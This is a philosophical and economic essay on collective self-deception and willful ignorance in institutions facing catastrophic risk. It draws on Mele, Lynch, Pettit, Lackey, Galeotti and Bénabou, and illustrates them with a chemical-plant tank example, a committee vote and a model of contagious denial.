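# Collective self-deception and willful ignorance in institutions facing catastrophic risk

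## Lying, error, self-deception and willful ignorance

Collective self-deception occurs when a group holds on to a false belief, despite the evidence its members have, because it has a motive to do so. Willful ignorance occurs when a person or institution suspects an unwelcome truth, could find it out, and chooses not to. Philosophers, economists, sociologists and lawyers study both, often to explain how a company or government disregarded a danger when the evidence was in its files or easy to get. These failures matter most when the risk is catastrophic, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of a society or human extinction.

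People disagree about whether groups can have beliefs at all, and courts have their own test for when ignorance counts as knowledge. Those who argue about either question usually borrow their terms from work on individual minds.

### The two paradoxes

A person deceives herself when she holds or avows a belief against the available evidence because she has a motive to hold it. Philosophers dispute nearly every part of that definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal version, in which some motive or emotion leads a person to acquire and keep a seemingly false belief despite contrary evidence, and her behavior may suggest that she is partly aware of the truth. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a businesswoman whose firm is failing. She has seen the balance sheets and heard the customers' complaints, and she is intelligent enough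 to interpret them, but she takes out a loan because she believes the firm will soon be profitable.

When one person deceives another, the deceiver ordinarily disbelieves what she wants her victim to believe, and she misleads the victim on purpose. If self-deception works the same way, two paradoxes follow. The static paradox concerns the self-deceiver's state of mind. A businesswoman who deceives herself about her failing firm must believe, as deceiver, that it will fail and, at the same time, believe as victim that it will not. The dynamic paradox concerns the process. She has to carry out a plan to fool herself, but a trick rarely works on someone who knows how it works and who is playing it. A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception in this strict sense is impossible, but most have looked for a way to avoid the paradoxes.

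### Intention or bias

Intentional accounts keep the model of deceiver and victim and divide the person between the two roles, sometimes over time. For example, an official destroys the records of her wrongdoing and plants false diary entries, counting on her poor memory. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads the diary and sincerely believes that she is innocent. Neither paradox arises, because the deceiver has forgotten the lie by the time the victim believes it. The philosopher Alfred Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, accepts that people can deliberately fool themselves in this way, but points out that such cases are very different from the usual ones. The businesswoman, for example, does not have a year in which to forget the deception.

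Other intentional accounts divide the mind into parts that exist at the same time. Donald Davidson argued that a person can believe both a claim and its opposite as long as some boundary keeps the two beliefs apart, because she never combines them into one contradictory thought. David Pears went further and at times treated the deceiving part of the mind as something close to an agent. Van Leeuwen objects that such a part would need its own goal, its own beliefs and knowledge of what the rest of the mind knows, which is a lot to assume in order to explain how someone deceives herself about a failing business.

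The experimental evidence that people can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time is weak. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices and found that some who denied hearing their own voice still showed the skin response that usually goes with recognizing it. They inferred that these people believed both that the voice was theirs and that it was not. Mele replies that a bodily reaction is not a belief, and that another team recorded similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances.

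Mele's own account starts from a weaker sense of "deceive". He once told his son that the son's keys were on a desk, wrongly believing it himself. He caused a false belief, and in that sense deceived his son, without intending to and without disbelieving what he said. Self-deception, he argues, is closer to this than to a con. He offers four conditions that are together enough for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

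1. The belief is false.
2. A motive biases how she treats evidence that bears on it.
3. That biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal way rather than through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence she has at the time supports the opposite belief better.

Mele later added two more conditions in reply to critics: the self-deceived person consciously thinks there is a significant chance that she is wrong, and she mistakes her reasoning for a properly conducted inquiry. He does not regard the fourth condition as necessary. Someone who gathers evidence selectively may end up with evidence that favors the false belief, and Mele would still call her self-deceived if much better contrary evidence was readily available. This matters for institutions because they can commission their own evidence.

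Mele relies on a study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda that shows the kind of bias he has in mind. Kunda gave 75 women and 86 men an article warning that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. The men, whom the article did not threaten, showed no such pattern. When the reported danger was modest, the gap among the women disappeared, which counts against the idea that heavy consumers are just harder to persuade about caffeine. The experiment showed people weighing the same information differently according to what they stood to lose, but it measured how convinced they were and did not show that anyone held an outright false belief.

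This account avoids both paradoxes because it doesn't require the businesswoman to have a hidden belief that the firm will fail or a plan to forget it. If she also avoids her accountant, a suspicion that she might be wrong is enough to explain why.

José Luis Bermúdez, who defends the intentional view, objects that Mele's account doesn't explain why a wish biases belief on one occasion and not on another, since people want many things to be true without coming to believe them. He calls this the selectivity problem. Mele answers that bias depends on how bad each possible mistake would be for the person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* recounts his example of a CIA officer suspected of treason, whose parents and staff all want him to be innocent. For his parents, the worse mistake would be wrongly believing him guilty, but wrongly believing him innocent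 could be dangerous for his staff, so they demand more evidence before they clear him.

Bermúdez replies that a low threshold for believing something does not guarantee self-deception. He later suggests, in *Self-deception and Selectivity* (2017), that the missing factor is an intention that grows out of how a person frames their situation. For example, a husband may see believing in his wife's fidelity as an act of loyalty, and come to believe in it for that reason without deliberating. I think Mele had already given the stronger reply, which is that whatever explains why the intention formed on this occasion might explain the bias directly, without the intention.

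Philosophers still dispute whether self-deception is intentional. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, takes a middle position, on which people deceive themselves through intentional actions but without intending to deceive themselves. Roşu (2023), in *Agency After the Fact*, argues that both camps miss the main difficulty, which is how people reorganize and reassess their beliefs. Mele's version has a practical advantage for judging institutions, though, because an investigator can look for a motive, a body of contrary evidence and a pattern of biased handling of that evidence, without having to show that anyone planned the deception.

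Self-deception is hard to establish from outside. In a commentary printed with Mele's article, Edward Johnson points out that an observer seldom knows exactly what evidence another person had, or how an unbiased person would have weighed it. Roy Baumeister and Karen Pezza Leith add that each step in a self-deceiver's reasoning can look reasonable on its own. In a survey of a million high school seniors, a quarter placed themselves in the top one percent for getting along with others. Some of them were right, and it would have been hard to refute any one of the others, so the bias is visible only in the combined results.

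### A manager and a pressure gauge

Suppose a manager runs a chemical plant on the edge of a town. One tank holds a toxic gas and is safe up to 12 bar, but today the pressure is 14 bar. A shutdown would cost the plant its largest contract, and in every version of the story she keeps the tank in service.

In the honest-error version, the gauge has jammed at 9. A technician calibrated it last month, nothing else looks odd, and she believes the reading. If she has also left unread a manufacturer's notice warning that this model sticks, she is negligent. She is not willfully ignorant, because she did not leave the notice unread in order to stay ignorant. Lynch makes the same distinction in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, using Holly Smith's example of a doctor who damages a baby's eyesight because the doctor hasn't read the latest medical journal.

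Concealment means knowing of a hazard and hiding it from others. Here the gauge reads 14, and the manager believes it but writes 9 in the log. Her entry is also a lie, but she could conceal the pressure without lying, by locking the gauge room and walking the safety inspector around the other side of the plant. Lynch argues that hiding a fact does not always deceive anyone, as when a man covers a birthmark with a high collar. But people who trust someone to disclose a danger, as the inspector does, will take silence to mean that there is none. The manager herself has no false belief about the tank.

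Wishful thinking needs a version with less evidence. The tank is new, nobody has fitted a gauge, and she assumes that the pressure is fine because she wants the contract. Her motive is the one she would have in self-deception, but she has no strong evidence against her belief. (Defenders of the intentional view draw this boundary elsewhere: for them the self-deceiver has an intention that the wishful thinker lacks.)

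In a case of self-deception, the gauge reads 14 for three weeks and two operators report a hissing relief valve. The manager remembers a gauge that failed years ago and decides that this one has failed too. She takes the hissing as a sign that the valve is working. She spends a long time on the temperature log, which is normal, and consults the one engineer who has always thought the tank was stronger than it needed to be. By the time she tells the inspector that the tank is safe, she believes it.

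In willful ignorance, a person suspects a problem and avoids finding out whether it is real. Suppose an operator tells a plant manager that a tank's relief valve is noisy, which can mean a worn seal or too much pressure. The manager could walk across the yard to the pump house and check the pressure gauge in five minutes, but a reading above 12 would oblige her to shut the tank down. She stays in her office and asks the operators to stop sending her the readings. She suspects that the tank is unsafe, but she has not formed a belief either way.

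According to Lynch, a person is willfully ignorant of a truth if she suspects it with good reason, knows a way to find out, could do so without excessive burden, avoids doing so because she does not want to know, and at least arguably ought to know. His main example is Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who wrote that after a friend warned him never to visit a certain concentration camp, he asked no questions because he did not want to know what was happening there. Lynch accepts this account only for the sake of argument. Speer may have known much more, in which case his confession of willful ignorance was a lie.

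The self-deceiver has seen the unwelcome evidence and explains it away, while the willfully ignorant person avoids it and can be fully aware that she is doing so. One condition can turn into the other. If the manager, still in her office, starts telling herself that the operator always fusses and that the seal must be worn, she replaces a justified suspicion with an unjustified belief.

Wieland (2016), in *Willful Ignorance*, thinks a person can be willfully ignorant without suspecting the truth. It is enough that the person could and should have considered some fact but did not because it was inconvenient. The person may want to carry on as before, to protect their image after something has gone wrong, or to avoid learning that someone they care about has done wrong. Wieland gives the example of shoppers who buy goods made in slavery-like conditions. Shoppers who care about working conditions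 often suspect the truth, while those who don't care never think about it. Under Lynch's definition, which requires suspicion, only the shoppers who care could be willfully ignorant, which seems backwards.

The objection is a good one, because a narrow definition does favor people who never let a suspicion form. But Wieland's definition requires that the inconvenience cause the failure to look, and he does not analyze that causal link further. Without evidence of it, an outsider cannot tell avoidance from carelessness. Suspicions leave traces in memos, minutes and complaints, so the narrower definition is safer for institutions. On that definition, willful ignorance is staying uninformed on purpose about something one suspects and could find out.

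### Four questions to ask of an institution

Whether an institution lied, made an error, deceived itself or remained willfully ignorant depends on what it suspected, what it could have found out, whether it avoided finding out and, if so, why.

| Version | What did she suspect? | What could she have found out? | Did she avoid finding out? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Nothing | The true pressure, but only by doubting a sound-looking gauge | No | No motive involved |
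| Negligence | Nothing | That the gauge sticks, from the notice | No, she never got round to it | Carelessness |
| Concealment | She knew | Nothing more | No, she hid it from others | To keep the contract |
| Wishful thinking | Little or nothing | The pressure, by fitting a gauge | Not on purpose | She wanted the contract |
| Self-deception | Perhaps that she might be wrong | She already had the evidence | She explained it away | She wanted the contract |
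| Willful ignorance | High pressure, on good grounds | The pressure, in five minutes | Yes | A high reading would force a shutdown |

The contract supplies a motive in four of the six rows, so a motive proves very little without answers to the other questions. A suspicion counts only if there were good grounds for it; Lynch would not call a hypochondriac willfully ignorant for skipping a blood test after a fortune-teller's warning, even if he turned out to be ill. What an institution could have found out depends on the effort and money needed to investigate that case and every similar one. A shopper could look up the maker of one toothbrush, but hardly the maker of everything he buys. An organization with hundreds of conceivable hazards can make a similar argument, though it weakens as the hazard gets graver. Avoidance may be an omission, like not crossing the yard, or it may take some effort,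 as when she had to stop readings that would otherwise have arrived. The reason for it has to be a wish not to know, rather than laziness or a lack of curiosity.

### Why catastrophic risks favor not knowing

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, contrasts rare catastrophic risks with the overuse of shared resources, which societies can learn from experience to control. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no track record to learn from, and people learn very little from quiet years. If a tank is estimated to have a one-in-ten chance of bursting each year, the probability of thirty years without an accident is about 4 percent, so such a run would be strong evidence that the estimate is too high. If the chance is one in a thousand, the probability of thirty quiet years is 97 percent; if it is one in a hundred thousand, it is 99.97 percent. A clean record therefore barely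 helps the manager tell those last two risks apart, although one is a hundred times the other. She can honestly mistake the record for proof of safety or use it to explain away a warning. Outside pressure to check the tank is often weak as well. Wiener argues that rare catastrophic risks worry experts more than the public, the reverse of the pattern for dangers people have lived through. On Mele's account, people also need less evidence for a comfortable belief when being wrong would do them little harm. A shutdown would lose the plant its contract this year, while most of the harm from a burst tank would fall on the town. With the largest risks, much of the harm would fall on people not yet born, who cannot press anyone to check.

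## Whether a group can deceive itself

The plant manager explained away the reading on her pressure gauge entirely in her own head. In a larger company, one person may read the gauge, another may want the contract and a third may write the safety report. If the report is wrong even though the company had the readings, people often say the company deceived itself. They may only be summarizing what certain employees did, or they may mean something that is true of the company but of none of its employees.

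Alfred Moore points out in *Reality check* (2020) that the static paradox largely disappears for groups, because nobody finds it strange that a group contains people with opposite beliefs. The dynamic paradox is less troublesome too, since a trick that rarely works on the person playing it can easily work on a colleague. But tricking a colleague is ordinarily called deception, and it isn't obvious why anyone should call it self-deception.

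### Self-deception shared among members

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held the summative account, on which a group's belief is nothing more than the beliefs of its members. On this view, "students think tuition is too high" means that most students think so. A group is then self-deceived when most of its members hold the same false belief against the evidence, each because of the same wish.

A thousand shareholders who each privately explain away the same bad report fit this description, but they are only deceiving themselves in parallel. The philosopher Roy Dings adds that self-deception is properly social only if each person uses others as a means of deceiving herself and would not manage it without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to believe that climate change is not a serious problem. Nearly everyone she knows believes this, but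 she isn't yet using them to deceive herself. Then she takes a class in environmental science and meets evidence she can't shake off alone, so she seeks out like-minded people to reassure her. She could also persuade others and then treat their agreement as support for the belief.

William Ruddick describes a small-scale version of group self-deception, which he calls joint self-deception. A woman with cancer attends only to signs that she will recover. A friend who dreads losing her comes to the same belief in the same way, and each draws confidence from the other, though neither has to intend this.

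However, social support alone cannot make a belief self-deceptive. If a new employee thinks a tank is safe only because everyone at the plant tells her so, her colleagues have misled her, and she has not deceived herself. This makes the summative account hard to apply to a large institution, where most employees have never seen the test results and so have no evidence to explain away. It fits a board or a small team much better.

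### Beliefs that belong to the group

On the non-summative account, a group can believe something that most of its members do not. Zsámboki's master's thesis, *Organisational self-deception* (2024), gives the example of a university president who announces that the university believes its academic calendar is bad for students. The announcement doesn't sound false, even though most people at the university may never have thought about the calendar.

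Margaret Gilbert explains such cases by joint commitment. Members of a group openly show that they are willing to commit themselves to a belief as a body, and each knows that the others have done so. A company's directors might jointly commit to believing whatever the chief executive recommends, even if several of them have private doubts. On this view, the board deceives itself when its shared aims lead it to adopt a false belief despite the evidence it has. Gilbert thinks a joint commitment to profit, for example, can make executives lose sight of moral limits they used to accept.

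In *Groups with Minds of their Own*, the philosopher Philip Pettit makes the stronger claim that some organized groups have minds "starkly discontinuous with the mentality of their members". His argument rests on a puzzle about voting, which the next example illustrates.

Jennifer Lackey, in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), objects that accounts like Gilbert's and Pettit's make it too easy for a group to choose its beliefs. She imagines a tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking causes cancer but vote to accept that it is safe. If the vote settles what the company believes, the company isn't lying when it says smoking is safe. Lackey holds instead that a group believes something only if a significant share of its "operative members", the people with influence over its decisions, believe it, and if their combined grounds do not contradict one another. On her account, the directors'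 private knowledge counts, so the company is lying. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, describes this view as moderately deflationary, which puts Lackey closer to the summative account than to Gilbert or Pettit.

The tobacco example gives a good reason not to treat an institution's official position as proof of what it believes. If it were proof, any board that was concealing what it knew could count as self-deceived just by passing a resolution.

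### A safety committee votes

Suppose the company that owns the chemical plant has built a second tank. Three engineers, Ruth, Omar and Ingrid, must decide whether to delay its first use. They agree that a delay is necessary if and only if two claims are true: the relief valve can stick, and the tank wall would fail if it did. Both claims are true, and the company's test records support them.

| | Can the valve stick? | Would the wall then fail? | Delay? |
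|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Ingrid | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Omar has misread a strength calculation, and Ingrid has overlooked a batch of valve tests. Both errors are honest, and each engineer's views are consistent. But the committee votes two to one on each question, accepting that the valve can stick and that the wall would then fail, while rejecting the delay that follows from those two claims.

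Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* includes a version from legal scholarship, in which three judges must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant confessed under coercion. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a coerced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favor a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

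The engineers can escape the contradiction in two ways. They can vote on each claim about the tank and accept what follows, which means delaying, or they can vote only on the delay, which means the tank goes into service. Christian List and Pettit proved that this kind of choice is unavoidable, because no voting rule can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, give each member equal weight, decide each question only by the votes on that question, and still guarantee a complete and consistent result. List and Pettit conclude that a group that wants to be consistent must sometimes form judgments of its own. For instance, if the engineers vote on the two claims, the committee believes that a delay is necessary, although Ruth is the only member who believes this.

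Now suppose the plant manager chairs the meeting but has no vote. She wants the tank in service because of the contract, so she asks the engineers to vote only on the delay. The minutes record that the safety committee found no delay necessary, and the company relies on that finding. If she had put the two claims to a vote, the same three engineers, with their opinions unchanged, would have kept the tank out of service.

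The manager doesn't have to break any rule to do this. Pettit argues in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of a group reasoning together does not settle which voting method it should use. Each method also has advantages. Suppose that each engineer has an 80 percent chance of being right about each claim, independently of the others. When a delay is necessary, voting on the two claims detects this about 80 percent of the time, and a single vote on the delay detects it about 70 percent of the time. But when only one of the claims is true, so that no delay is necessary, the single vote produces a false alarm about 7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for voting on the two claims. The manager can truthfully say that her method is quicker and causes fewer false alarms. Her wish may have determined only which of these facts she noticed.

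The committee as a whole now comes close to meeting Mele's four conditions for self-deception. Its belief that no delay is necessary is false, and its evidence supports the opposite. A motive affected how it handled that evidence, and without that influence it would have reached the right answer. But none of the engineers had the motive, so whether the committee deceived itself depends on whether the manager's wish counts as the committee's own. If she acted for a private bonus, it is more natural to say that she manipulated three honest engineers. If everyone at the company depends on the contract and the company's committee chairs always choose this kind of vote, the wish looks much more like the company's.

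Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, thinks that examples like this count against group minds. Whoever sets the agenda can control the result, and so can members who misstate their opinions. For example, even if the committee voted on the two claims, Omar could prevent a delay by saying that the valve cannot stick when he believes it can. Moen applies a rule of parsimony, that one should not attribute more of a mind to something than is needed to explain its behavior. The manager's wish and the engineers' opinions explain everything the committee did. Moen accepts that it may still be useful to talk about groups as if they were agents, as when scholars of international relations talk about what a country wants.

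This is a strong argument against treating the committee as a thinker in addition to its members. It leaves open whether "self-deceived" can describe how the four people's wishes and errors combined. A list of the engineers' mistakes would not show that the voting method turned two minority errors into the committee's official finding.

### Different people take different steps

Anna Elisabetta Galeotti's book *Political Self-Deception* (2018) gives the most detailed account of how self-deception could be spread over a group. In *Political Self-Deception revisited* (2020), she argues that self-deception in politics is almost always produced collectively, with different people taking different steps toward it.

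In a typical case, the careers of a leader and the leader's advisers depend on something being true. Some of the advisers want to please the leader and look for evidence for a plan that fits what the leader wants to believe. The leader welcomes the plan, and the advisers take this as a further sign that it is good. Members with doubts see what looks like agreement and either keep quiet or give up their doubts. By the end, each person's confidence rests largely on the others' confidence. Galeotti puts more weight on the leader's power than the psychologist Irving Janis did in his theory of groupthink, which explains bad decisions by the pressure to agree in close-knit groups. In her view, members come to care more about their own position in the group than about what is at stake in the decision. Each of them then has less to lose by being wrong, which on Mele's account makes a comfortable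 belief easier to acquire.

Galeotti's main example is the case for invading Iraq in 2003. American and British leaders said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but searches after the invasion found none. Part of the evidence was an alleged deal in which Niger would sell uranium to Iraq. Galeotti identifies three elements that together made this deal look like confirmation of the weapons: the motive to carry out a policy, the anxiety caused by evidence against it, and a biased search for information in its favor. As Moore reads her, these elements can belong to different people at different times. An official who wants the invasion might never see how weak the evidence is. An analyst who searches for confirmation might care only about giving his superiors what they asked for, and whoever receives the result might not know how selective the search was.

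Galeotti argues that the leaders were sincere about the weapons, because if they had been lying, they could have planted some in Iraq, or at least avoided the searches that embarrassed them. The searches are decent evidence that the people who ordered them expected to find something, although a liar might also order a search because refusing would look suspicious. They are much weaker evidence of sincerity about the uranium, since a person can sincerely believe that a country has weapons and still knowingly exaggerate one piece of evidence for it. Galeotti also says that the leaders' public reasons for the war differed from their real ones, so her own account includes some deception alongside the self-deception. Her outline shows how the steps could be divided among several people, but establishing that they were would require a record of who saw which evidence, and when.

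Moore objects that Galeotti conflates the two accounts of group belief. She seems to mean that the group deceives itself although no member goes through the whole process when she says that different people take different steps, but she also says that the false belief ends up "collectively shared", which seems to mean that most members are individually self-deceived. If a group can deceive itself without deceiving all its members, some members may still be able to resist. Moore even suggests that a stubborn minority could help if it clung to the opposite view against the evidence, because it would look for facts that the majority preferred to ignore.

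Galeotti replies that the result does have features of its own, such as a group's illusion that it is invulnerable. But she doubts that self-deceived individuals could correct a self-deceived group. She says the experiments on diverse groups that Moore finds encouraging involve people who all want the right answer, whereas advisers who depend on a leader also want to keep the leader's favor. Her reply persuasively explains why dissent fails in such groups, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity, because an adviser who privately disagrees and keeps quiet is not self-deceived, no matter how many of the group's steps he takes part in.

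In *Institutional self-deception*, a Rhodes University thesis, Jacot-Guillarmod defends the non-summative view without reservation. Jacot-Guillarmod argues that existing explanations all end up describing individuals, either a few key people who deceive themselves or a whole membership that shares one self-deceptive belief. The thesis's own position is that an institution can be self-deceived when none of its members is, and that it can also lie to itself, which is distinct from self-deception. If that is right, a self-deceived institution should change its structure and procedures, because there may be no self-deceived employee to correct.

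In Zsámboki's example of how a group might deceive itself, a company's communications department publicizes only good results. Someone uses its press releases to write the annual performance report, and the company ends up with an inflated view of its own success. The publicists may know what they left out, the writer of the report may be careless, and the managers may believe what they read. A motive could make this self-deception rather than negligence, and Zsámboki proposes that a group can have a desire that goes beyond the motives of its individual members. Such a desire may require only that the company reward people who bring good news and punish people who bring bad news, which an investigator could check from pay and promotion records.

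### The skeptic's case

A skeptic can explain most of these cases without self-deception, by saying that some people knew the truth and hid it, and others believed them. If the analysts who passed on the uranium claim knew it was weak, and their superiors believed it, then the analysts misled their superiors. "The government deceived itself" would be a metaphor for this, much as Quinton thought all talk of group minds was "plainly metaphorical".

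Hyska describes a case that seems to fit this reading well. At a press conference, a drug company's spokesperson has to say whether an opioid pill is safe when crushed. She doesn't know about confidential tests showing that it is dangerous, so she makes her best guess and says that it is safe. Most of the directors have seen the tests. On Lackey's account, the company has just asserted something that it does not believe, and for the moment it doesn't realize this. Hyska then adds an executive who kept the spokesperson and the directors from finding out what each other knew or would say, so that nobody could accuse the company of intending to deceive.

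Hyska suggests that groups with this structure could also lie to themselves. A company's directors may hold its beliefs, while its spokespeople make its statements and other people form its intentions. This resembles the accounts that divide one mind into a deceiver and a victim, except that a company really does have parts with their own goals and knowledge. The biologist Robert Trivers similarly likened NASA's leaders before the Challenger accident to the conscious part of a mind. For the skeptic, though, the comparison shows only ordinary deception, because the parts of a company are people and a scheming executive is lying to someone else.

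Attributing a deception to a group rather than to its members affects who takes the blame. Lackey recounts how Volkswagen blamed "a couple of software engineers" for the device that let its cars cheat emissions tests. National Semiconductor, after failing to test chips that it sold to the US Defense Department, instead accepted full responsibility as a company and denied that any individual employee deserved blame. Saying that a company deceived itself can protect a guilty executive in the same way. But a skeptic who insists on finding a liar may pick a scapegoat and leave a bad procedure in place.

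The skeptic's reading is weakest when nobody lied and the truth was still available. That is what happened in the tank committee, if the manager did not know how the vote would go. Another case is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which each person wrongly thinks she is in the minority. Imagine that every director of the drug company has seen the test results showing that the pill is dangerous, but believes the others think it is safe. Hyska points out that on Lackey's account, the company would then believe that the pill is unsafe while also believing that it believes the pill is safe. All the directors know of the danger, and none has lied to the others. But they may still be guilty of concealment if they stay silent while patients take the pill.

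An investigator should therefore start with the skeptic's version and ask who knew what, and whom they told. She has reason to say the group deceived itself only if the answers don't explain the false belief. That would be the case if, for example, she found that the engineers were honest but the voting method consistently favored the answer the company wanted.

### Who can say that a group is self-deceived

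Even a complete record of who knew what would not settle how strong the evidence was. The philosopher Sissela Bok warned that a charge of self-deception depends heavily on what the accuser considers indisputable. The sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin thought witchcraft was indisputably real and concluded that people who couldn't see it were deceiving themselves. In a dialogue by Petrarch, the character Saint Augustine says much the same about people who pursue earthly pleasures instead of contemplating their sins. A modern reader would not accept the evidence that either accuser thought people were ignoring.

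Someone who is certain that a technology will cause a catastrophe, or certain that it is harmless, could make Bodin's mistake about anyone who disagrees. When the risk is unprecedented, there is unlikely to be a track record that settles who is right.

Galeotti tries to avoid the problem by asking what an observer who did not share the group's wish would conclude from the same evidence. Moore doubts that this is enough. He draws on the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Two engineers who are not deceiving themselves might agree that a tank has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bursting each year and still disagree about whether to call it safe, because one cares more about the town and the other about the jobs at the plant.

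Hindsight makes a charge of self-deception look easier to prove than it is. People now ask how Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, could have believed in the Iraqi weapons. Moore replies that the evidence came in over time, and that there is no clear point at which growing evidence against a theory makes it irrational to keep holding it. Outsiders may also lack information that the group had. Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger in 1968 that access to secrets would make it hard for him to learn from anyone without it, because he would always wonder what they would say if they knew what he knew. An official can use secrets in this way to dismiss every critic, but may also know something that the critic doesn't.

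Galeotti replies that her observer only has to be free of the particular wish in question, not impartial about everything. When a woman explains away the signs of her husband's affair, her friends have values and emotions of their own, but they can see what she is doing because they aren't desperate for her marriage to be fine. This answers part of Moore's objection, but it doesn't help when the observer has the opposite wish. A company's competitor or a campaigner against it may be free of the company's hopes and still read every ambiguous test as proof of danger.

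### Evidence that would separate the readings

Galeotti proposes that an observer look for three things: circumstances that put pressure on the group, including evidence that threatens something it wants; flaws in the group's reasoning; and a motive without which it could reasonably have avoided those flaws. She thinks the three together make self-deception highly probable, but admits that real cases usually mix error, uncertainty, dishonesty and self-deception. Her conditions are more useful for distinguishing self-deception from honest error than for determining whether the group or only its members were self-deceived.

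Private records from the time help distinguish collective self-deception from other explanations. If the engineers wrote in their own notes that a tank was dangerous but signed a report calling it safe, they concealed the danger. If most of them explained away the same readings in their notes, they shared the self-deception. If the notes are honest and each person saw only part of the contrary evidence, the problem was probably how the company combined what they knew.

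People's actions are also evidence of what they believe, especially when being wrong could harm them. Managers who keep their own offices next to the tank probably think it is safe. A company that calls the tank safe but quietly moves its headquarters upwind is harder to interpret. Zsámboki would treat this conflict as a possible sign of group self-deception, in which the company is somewhere between believing and not believing. But the company would behave the same way if the people who planned the move knew the tank was unsafe and the people who wrote the safety statement didn't, so an investigator would have to find out who ordered the move and why.

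A single biased decision is usually easy to defend, so it helps to compare many of them. The plant manager could say that she prefers a single vote because it is quick, but that explanation would become doubtful if she changed methods whenever it suited her. A single vote can prevent a delay when two faults are required, while voting on each fault separately can prevent one when either fault is enough, as in the retrial case. A chair who chose whichever method prevented the delay would be following her wish to avoid delay rather than a preference for speed. This pattern would show her motive, though not whether she was aware of it. If her successors did the same, it would be harder to blame one person's character.

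Later decisions can help to show whether a group's judgment is more than its members' opinions. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes such a test for the Supreme Court, using cases where the court's stated reasoning includes a premise that only a minority of the judges accepted. If later courts give that premise as much weight as reasoning that had majority support, this suggests that the court has a mind of its own. If they give more weight to what most of the judges actually thought, the court's view reduces to its members' views. An investigator could look for something similar at the chemical plant, where two of the three engineers thought the valve could stick but the committee officially found that no delay was necessary. When the company orders valves for its next tank, its engineers will have to rely on either the majority's opinion or the official finding.

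## Why denial spreads among people who share a fate

Under the summative account, a company can be called self-deceived if most of its managers explain away the same bad news, but this doesn't explain why they all did it at once. In the economist Roland Bénabou's model, presented in *Groupthink* (2013), denial spreads because each person's denial leads to actions that harm the others, which makes the truth harder for them to face. This happens even though nobody in the model pressures anyone to agree or treats a colleague's optimism as evidence.

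### A shared project and a bad report

Suppose the chemical company owns many plants, and each plant manager must decide whether to install a new kind of tank. The managers' savings and pensions are tied to the company. Each new tank adds to the company's profits if the design is sound, but if it is flawed, each one adds to the accidents and lawsuits that all the managers will pay for.

The managers begin by reading the same test report, which is good with probability q and otherwise bad. A manager who gets a bad report can accept it, which Bénabou calls realism, or suppress it and carry on as if it had been good, which he calls denial. She may do this consciously or not, for example by disputing the report or by not thinking about it. Next she decides whether to install the tank, which costs her an effort c. Later she receives her payoff:

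θ × [α × her own choice + (1 − α) × the average choice of the others]

The manager's choice is 1 if she installs the tank and 0 if she doesn't. The value of the project, θ, is θH after a good report and θL after a bad one. The weight of her own action is α, so when α is low, her fate depends mostly on what other people do.

While she waits for the outcome, she also enjoys or dreads what she expects. Expecting a payoff of 1 adds an amount s to her well-being, and expecting a loss of 1 subtracts s. The last two numbers in the model are the discount factor δ, which makes future payoffs count for less if it is below 1, and m, which measures any strain from denial itself, such as having to avoid certain colleagues.

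A denier cannot fool herself completely. She knows she would remember a good report whether or not she had received one, so she learns nothing from her memory and still assigns the original probability q to the report having been good.

### Why one person's denial encourages another's

For example, let θH = 1, θL = −2, q = 0.9, α = 0.5, c = 0.2, δ = 1, m = 0 and s = 1, and suppose the report is bad.

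Suppose the other managers are in denial and will install their tanks. A manager who faces the facts won't install one, but she will still lose 1 because of theirs. She also dreads that loss while she waits, which costs her another 1, so her total is −2. If she joins in the denial, she spends 0.2 on installing her tank and eventually loses 2, because her own tank adds to the damage. While she waits, her expectations are worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 to her. Her total is then −0.2 − 2 + 0.7 = −1.5, which is better than −2.

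Now suppose the others are realists. If she is one too, nobody installs a tank and she gets 0. If she denies the report, she spends 0.2, loses 1 through her own tank and enjoys a hope worth 1, for a total of −0.2. (She hopes for the full 1 because someone who normally faces bad news can trust her memory of a good report.)

| Her situation | If she faces the facts | If she denies them | Gain from denial |
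|---|---|---|---|
| The others deny the report | −2.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| The others are realists | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| She is on her own (α = 1) | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Bénabou's central result, which he calls the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle, is that denial is contagious when other people's denial harms you. When their denial helps you, it makes you less likely to deny the problem yourself. For instance, a bank's ordinary mortgages may stay profitable in a mild recession, so a loan officer benefits if her colleagues are too optimistic to slow their lending. The recession then threatens her less, and she finds it easier to admit that it has started.

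Realism and denial can both sustain themselves only if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL).

In the example, this inequality is 0.3 < 1. The left-hand side is the hope a manager gives up because a habitual denier can't fully trust good news. The right-hand side is the harm that the others' denial does to her, which she can put out of her mind only by joining them. The difference between the two sides, 0.7, equals the difference between the gains of +0.5 and −0.2 in the table.

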